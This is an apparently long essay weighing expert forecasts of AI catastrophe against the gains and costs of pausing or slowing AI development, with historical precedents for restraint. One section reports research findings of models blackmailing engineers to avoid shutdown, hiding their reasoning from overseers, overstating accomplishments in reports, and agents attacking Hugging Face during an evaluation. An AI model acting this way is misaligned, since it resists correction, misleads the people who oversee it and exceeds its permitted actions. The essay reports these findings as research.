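LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September: 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter of these experts were computer scientists, whereas AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research. *Wave 2* also surveyed 58 superforecasters, who had predicted geopolitical events unusually well in earlier tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

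The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population, currently more than 800 million people, within five years. For comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3%. AI must also be the direct cause, and disempowerment without mass death does not count.

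The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert, making no assumption about the speed of AI progress, puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures fall to 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If it is rapid, they rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples from the rapid scenario, such as AI that finds new cancer cures on its own and finishes years of research in days or weeks. In 2025, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for a scenario in between.

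The 23% may already be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. If experts became certain of rapid progress but kept their other views, their overall figure for 2100 would rise from 5% to 10%.

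### What the fivefold gap measures

In the forecasts, a catastrophe is five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. The two scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030, not why, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the benefit of slowing down. Progress might be slow because governments signed an agreement, chips ran short or current methods stopped working. If the methods stopped working, developers would have little to race towards, whereas under an agreement a developer that cheated could still move fast.

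LEAP's slow scenario also describes a world without powerful AI by 2030, and much of its lower risk may come from that. Restraint might only delay such AI, as in Gan's model, where companies that slow down end up with the same AI later, after more safety research.

Both scenarios leave open what happens after 2030, when at least nine tenths of the century's risk falls. A slow start could lead to a reckless race in the 2040s, and a rapid start could end in a treaty. The 2% and 10% figures are averages over all such futures.

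Experts' forecasts suggest that the total risk of a catastrophe of this size is about half as high with slow AI progress as with rapid progress, not a fifth as high. The median expert sees a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median estimate of AI's share of the total risk is 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If AI contributes 2 percentage points with slow progress and that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. This calculation is rough because medians do not combine exactly.

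The forecasters' written reasons are more useful for judging restraint. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Deliberately slowing down would give them more time. How much this would help depends on how people used the time, and the panel did not estimate that.

### Smaller disasters

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both see an even chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance of one by 2035.

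Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer. Some thought such events would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed 10% of humanity. Tan is less hopeful and argues that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, but allows that new rules could.

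Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about these smaller disasters, though in an earlier tournament they had been far less worried than experts about catastrophe and extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and climate change. It used team competition and cash prizes to encourage accuracy. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

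The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. A catastrophe again meant the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. For AI-caused extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people alive, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. These medians come from 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts.

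The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that specialists had the knowledge and superforecasters had the skill at prediction, so each group should have learned from the other. Their views did not converge, but the debate may not have fully tested persuasion, since one participant later wrote that they had engaged less than they wanted because of the effort it took.

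A smaller follow-up in 2023 gave 22 people with opposing views more opportunity to work through their disagreements. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other's view.

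Later events have not settled who was right. *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, though both had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) finds that, for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

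This is a reason to think the superforecasters' 2022 risk figures were too low, because people who expect weak AI will also expect little danger from it. But it doesn't test their views on danger itself, since a forecaster could be wrong about when powerful AI arrives and still be right that people would keep it under control.

### What safety leaders expect

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

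Selection bias raises these figures. People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, and the organisers then chose whom to invite. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The results include only those who consented, though it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the figures.

The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes, not just AI. One respondent attributed most of their figure to effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means, and one would not count a future that humanity had deliberately handed to successors who shared its values.

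The safety leaders could be right despite this selection effect. They have probably thought about the arguments more than most AI researchers, since few researchers in the survey described earlier had heard of instrumental convergence. But the safety leaders were also already concerned about AI, so it is unclear from their survey whether their knowledge or their prior concern produced the 25% figure.

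### Asking the AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, which search the web before they answer. In September 2026, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute points out that the best models now match superforecasters on its benchmark, but the benchmark scores questions that resolve soon, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 75 years ahead.

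In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' general extinction question. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the human answers.

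### Which figures can be compared

All the figures in the table are medians.

| Event | Who answered, and when | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | |
| Same | LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% | |
| Same | LEAP experts, any speed, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | |
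| Same | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | |
| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | |
| Same | Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | |
| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Concerned group, 2023 | | | 20% | |
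| Same | Sceptical group, 2023 | | | 0.12% | |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | | | 25% | |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | | | | 5% |
| Same | 241 language models, November 2026 | | | | 10% |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | | 62% | | |
| Same | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | | 70% | | |
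| Same | LEAP public, 2026 | | 35% | | |

LEAP's forecasts for its slow and rapid scenarios are the most directly comparable, because the same people forecast the same event at the same time. The two tournament groups also answered identical questions.

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance to nearly the same event that LEAP's experts later put at 5%. The tournament had about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

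The gap between the safety leaders' 25% and LEAP's 5% may overstate how much the two groups disagree, because only the safety leaders' figure includes disempowerment without mass death and causes other than AI. The AI researchers, whose estimate was also 5%, were asked a question closer to the safety leaders', though it covered only AI and had no deadline. Selection probably explains much of the fivefold difference between the researchers and the safety leaders.

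Even changing the definition of disaster changes the forecasts a great deal. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely.

### Forecasts that assume a pause or a treaty

No panel of human forecasters appears to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe under a pause or a treaty. A few studies came close. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* covers safeguards rather than the speed of AI development. It reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards and then assuming that they add practical, cost-effective ones.

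*AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a workshop that set out to measure which policies reduce AI risk. In one scenario, the United States leads the world from a pause towards a treaty that bans the largest training runs. The forecasters were pessimistic about a real treaty that included both the United States and China.

Other forecasts concern timing or restraint. The forecasting group Sentinel gave 2039 as its median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports a panel's estimate of the chance that pacing will cause at least a year's delay in AI that matches top human experts. Neither forecast gives the risk that would remain.

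The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper on its AI models includes preliminary forecasts conditional on particular policies. Language models produced these forecasts, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the skills that AI forecasters have yet to prove.

A forecast that assumed a pause could still mislead. Oscar points out that the most dangerous futures are also the most likely to produce frightening warnings, which would lead to a pause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 40% in the hard case and 4% in the easy one, and a pause would halve the risk in both cases. Because of warnings, the chance of a pause is 60% in the hard case and 10% in the easy one. Catastrophe would then be more likely in futures with a pause (about 17%) than in those without one (about 15%),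 even though pausing reduces the risk.

Futures with a pause are then mostly hard ones and have an average risk of about 17%, while futures without a pause are mostly easy ones and have an average risk of about 15%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would report a higher risk with a pause than without, even though the pause halves the risk wherever it happens. Greenblatt's estimates for his different plans could be distorted in the same way. A panel could avoid this distortion by asking about a pause that begins for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has turned out to be.

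## What would slower development gain, and what would it cost?

Nobody has a good forecast of the risk under a pause, so the case for slowing down depends on what people would do with the extra time. But if advanced AI would end death from disease, accidents and old age, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. For people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project expect delay to lower it by far more than that, but recent safety research only partly supports their optimism.

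### What developers could learn

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He compares studying their misbehaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far better subjects for this research. He believes that if developers gained a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

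This requires researchers to learn something from today's models that will still be true of stronger ones. They are certainly learning. Anthropic had found that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious remedy, training a model on similar scenarios, improved its scores on the blackmail test but not in separate audits. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that such training also makes the test a worse guide to how the model really behaves. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Nobody could have discovered this with a model too weak to attempt blackmail, which supports Amodei's point about 2023.

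Other findings are less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that giving a model documents about misaligned AI partway through training made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests. If the effects of alignment training can disappear in the next stage of one model's training, they may well not carry over to a much stronger model.

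The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in the same month that models are becoming harder to oversee. They increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This is a reason to study models now, while people can still read much of their reasoning, but it also means that methods that depend on reading it may soon stop working.

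Even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that the methods may all fail at about the same time, before AI is broadly superhuman. If so, two more years of refining them would do little to make the most dangerous stage safer.

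AI systems could do much of the extra research themselves, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says they sometimes write reports that convince reviewers they have accomplished something when they haven't. This happens even when a reviewer has been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A year of such research could therefore produce many reports but improve safety little. Fixing this flaw would also be a good use of the year, and researchers can work on it with the models they already have.

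The evidence supports a weaker claim than Amodei's. Studying current models yields findings, but nobody has shown how much those findings will help with much stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this as an open question, along with how productive safety research is and how well it scales with more compute. It looks for rules that would do tolerably well whatever the answers. Some uses of extra time don't depend on whether findings transfer to stronger models. Engineers can repair vulnerable software, health agencies can prepare for engineered diseases, and the public can debate how it wants people to use AI.

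### When waiting is dangerous

Delaying superintelligence can raise the total risk even if the extra time is well spent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay gives all other state risks (those that grow the longer a vulnerable situation lasts) more time to accumulate and leaves people exposed to dangers from other new technologies. A superintelligence that worked as intended might remove those dangers.

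Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out when faster technological progress makes survival more likely. It does when the only risk is state hazard, the risk from each year spent at a given stage of technology. If a stage carries a hazard of 1% a year, crossing it in ten years adds 0.10 to the total hazard, while crossing it in five adds 0.05. Staying there forever would eventually make a catastrophe certain. But the gain from speed can be small. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1% a year and rising, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Skipping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

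Whether slowing down reduces the total step hazard of a stage depends on how danger changes with speed. If each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, as Gan assumes, speed alone does not change the total. If the hazard at any moment rises with the square of the speed, perhaps because hurried people make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles the total. The table uses this second assumption to show a stage with both kinds of hazard.

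| Speed | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A quarter | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Half speed is safest here, and a tenth of full speed is twice as dangerous as full speed. In a January 2026 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

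Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns an acceleration of every technology at once, including protective ones, and they show how it can fail when only some technologies speed up. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where A grows with dangerous technology and x shrinks as safety measures improve, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² after t years, regardless of how fast A grows. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.2, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), therefore goes too far for AI when it reads the main result as a proof that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe.

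Slowing frontier development resembles this case to the extent that the pace of safety research and new laws doesn't depend on AI progress. But if safety researchers can learn only from more capable models, as Amodei says was true in 2023, then slowing AI also slows safety research, and much of the benefit disappears.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue for speed on the grounds that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on protection. The argument assumes that somebody sets policy sensibly for society as a whole, which racing developers don't do. The paper itself cites work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. The timescale may also be wrong for AI, since becoming rich enough to be careful by 2150 would be little help if the dangerous stage came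 in 2030. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft by Aschenbrenner, asked why its graphs covered centuries when people who worry about AI usually discuss the next 20 to 100 years.

### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI would stop all of these deaths immediately if it went well, and would kill everyone if it went badly. If it were delayed by a year, roughly 0.75% of people would die during the wait. Among people now alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

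The exact figure is slightly lower, because some people who die during the wait would have died in the extinction anyway. The delay breaks even at 0.6 points if the risk is 20%, and at 0.4 points if it is 50%. The table leaves out this correction and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
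| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI cures diseases but not ageing, so a person it saves gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| Only the interests of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country count | 0.07 points |
| Only the interests of someone with a 10% chance of dying this year count | 10 points |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 100, so an old or sick person and a healthy student could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how fast AI development should go.

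Specialists' estimates easily pass this test. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, a cap on risk that gains about a year lowers the chance of takeover by 35 percentage points. Greenblatt's newer figures imply a fall of 26 points from a delay of more than a decade, and about 7% of people would die in each decade of delay. But for someone who puts the total risk at 5%, as the median AI researcher does, after just under seven years waiting would no longer be worthwhile for people now alive, even if it removed all of that risk.

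The best reply to the objection that slowing AI would delay cures is that medical research would continue. Researchers could keep using existing AI to look for drugs, and slower development would still bring them better models, only later. A weaker reply is that clinical trials are slow anyway. Trials would delay the first cures at any pace of AI development, but starting a year later would still push each of those cures back by a year.

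### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines this trade-off much more fully, comparing AI to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

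That startling number compares launching now with never launching. If people can launch later, they should wait for as long as the risk is falling fast enough. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

m/(m + s),

where m is the yearly death rate and s is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay for a risk that starts at 20%.

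| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if 0.75% of people die each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of its current level | None | None |
| 10% | 10.4 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom also finds that waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and that a short wait is enough when it is very fast. He uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which assumes an average of 40 years of remaining life and the same risk of death every year. For a delay of a year or two, this overstates deaths about threefold, because most people alive today are not yet old. The 0.75% rate understates deaths over a long delay, because those people would age.

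Bostrom also argues that the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study that system directly, and would probably make their fastest progress in the first weeks or months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This extends Amodei's argument about bacteria, because if researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, they should be able to learn even more from the models of 2028.

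This plan is weak because it assumes the system is fairly safe until launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, and Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. A developer would also be most tempted to continue just when the plan calls for a pause, since its rivals might be only weeks behind.

In *Full speed ahead*, his reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent", though at 58 he has more to gain from speed than most people do. Another critic, in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, expected people to quote its calculations as a general case for haste. Bostrom answered that he was examining one component of ethics, the interests of people who already exist, and that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered.

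### Lost growth

Delay also postpones any economic boom that AI would bring. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would have been without it.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction such growth could justify. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds equally to a person's wellbeing. When it is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as income grows. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting, according to the working-paper version (Jones, 2023).

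| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people who already live comfortably, getting rich is a weak reason to risk extinction, and even infinite wealth would justify hardly any more risk. Longer lives are a much better reason, because a lower death rate reduces the chance of dying, just as a lower chance of extinction does. People in poor countries gain more from extra income and could reasonably accept more risk for it.

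Jones compares using AI with never using it, so these limits do not apply to a delay. His simpler model allows a rough conversion from lost growth to extinction risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so losing a year of 8 percentage points' extra growth is as bad as at most 8/6, or about 1.3, points of extinction risk. This figure falls as people become richer. Adding it to the 0.75 points for lost lives gives a break-even of about 2 points, still far below the risk reduction that Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project expect from delay. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added that possibility to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

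### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every future life, whereas a year's delay mostly harms people who are alive now. If future people count equally and there would be ten of them for everyone alive today, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by about 0.07 percentage points, instead of 0.75. With a thousand future people for each living one, the break-even reduction is less than 0.001 points.

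The figure cannot fall that far if waiting carries a risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them. A year's delay would then have to cut AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many people the future held, which is still much less than 0.75. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that people who value only their own survival should be more willing to risk deploying AGI than humanity as a whole should be, although its author was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even for humanity.

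One of Jones's results seems to contradict this, but it again assumes that the alternative is never to use AI. When he gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would enjoy the longer lives. If developers instead wait ten years and then succeed, later generations still get those longer lives.

A permanent pause would take those lives away. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anybody formally deciding that it should. In his model, even a 1% chance of this would add about a point to the break-even figure, more than a year's deaths add, because ordinary lifespans are so short compared with the ones people would miss. Pacing carries less of this risk than a complete stop because development continues, and lawmakers can write an end date into any limit.

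### Compute that piles up

Chip factories and data centres would keep growing during a pause unless the rules covered them too. When the pause ended, developers could use the added computing power to advance suddenly. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no practice with the systems in between.

The equation for progress in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) implies that a 12-month pause in research could delay the end of takeoff by only about five months. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, so developers would have four times as much after the pause and would finish takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. Safety researchers would have an extra year before takeoff began, but would be only about five months further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrived.

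Slowing development instead of stopping it avoids the sudden restart that follows a pause. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute used for capability research delays the end of takeoff by about four months, nearly as much as a year-long stop does. Developers could also use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research. The limit helps only while it lasts, since a company can switch those chips back to capability research overnight. A pause meant to gain a full year would therefore also have to limit the growth of compute, or lift its restrictions in stages.

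### Who may continue

Any limit on development gives somebody the power to decide who is exempt. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. Enforcing a long pause might also require a surveillance system, which could outlast its purpose. A country that restrains its own development might hand the lead to foreign rivals.

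Established companies could benefit too. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes pacing easier for the leading companies to accept, but a smaller competitor might object because the leaders would keep their advantage.

But racing also concentrates power. If AI takes over the research at one company, the gap between its internal models and everyone else's could become very large. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let followers catch up, and independent evaluators working inside the companies would make an abuse of power harder to hide. A rule that sets conditions any developer can meet is less likely to concentrate power than one that names the companies that may continue.

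### An option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed their case and found real evidence that AI research is becoming automated. For example, the length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. It is less clear whether automation has sped up progress overall. Anthropic's measurements of its Mythos models show a new, higher trend, but independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. IFP considers the risks plausible but hard to measure, and does not think they justify slowing down yet.

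It recommends preparing for the possibility instead. Government and industry would agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety research, defences against misuse, or products that bring existing AI to more people. IFP points out that progress under such a policy could still be much faster than today's. The policy partly answers the objection about lost benefits, because a company that shifts compute from research to customers delays future cures but spreads existing medical tools.

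IFP wants early measures to be useful even if the danger never materialises, and to avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that others could misuse. Its 23 proposals include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI, along with research into verification and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. These would cost very little compared with a year's delay. IFP also argues that a government with no plan might respond to a frightening incident with a far cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

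The option to slow development is useful only if someone would use it in time. IFP leaves the thresholds for when to use it to later work, and it describes a worrying case in which capability jumps as large as Mythos arrive every week or even every day. In that case, a threshold that took officials months to confirm would be useless, so they would have to decide most of their response before the first jump.

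## Have rivals held back a valuable technology before?

Rivals have held back technologies several times, but mostly ones they could do without. Five past attempts give some idea of when people would use an option to slow AI. Restraint largely held in three of them. The fourth never got started, and in the fifth a superpower cheated for 17 years.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford put off one such experiment after a colleague warned that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA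 from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The group admitted the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

The scientists gave up little. Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume behind physical and biological barriers. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The techniques had no practical application yet, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, so nobody was losing sales.

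Any laboratory with the recombinant DNA technique could have broken the pause, and there were no inspectors to catch it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US bioethics commission, says only that there were no known violations.

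At least one violation of the federal guidelines that followed stayed hidden for months. In early 1977, two researchers in San Francisco cloned rat genes using a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet certified. One of them destroyed his clones and repeated the work with a permitted carrier. His laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only in September, when a journalist reported it.

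Scientists complied at first because they feared the hazard, and later because a breach could have damaged public trust in them. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers holding position for a few laps under a caution flag, and thinks a permanent speed limit would have been very different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research prohibitions. But a pause of months on two types of experiment is weak evidence that they would accept the draft's restrictions on all research that advances AI capabilities.

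### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Under his plan, an international authority would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The plan's American designers thought inspections alone would not work. The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would give them up in stages as the controls took effect, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

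The Soviet Union could have cheated by hiding a bomb factory from the authority, and the United States by keeping its bombs and insisting that the controls were not yet good enough. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before setting up controls, and the United States wanted the reverse. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months of debate.

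The U.N. commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had paused its bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, by which time the American stockpile had grown to about 170.

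The Baruch Plan failed even though only two powers really mattered and Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Boudreaux's argument that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could meet the same objection if it were adopted while American companies are ahead.

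### Nuclear tests and arsenals

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to start again, and did so in September 1961, two days after announcing that it would.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from afar. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. None of the three countries has openly broken the treaty since, but they gave up little by signing it, because they moved their tests underground. About three quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground.

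The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when they capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not cap warheads, which satellites could not see, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. The world's stockpile grew to roughly 70,000 warheads by about 1986, then fell to about 12,000 by 2025.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, credits the early treaties with preparing the way for these reductions. That is plausible, but the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for such large arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, during the war in Ukraine.

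### The Biological Weapons Convention

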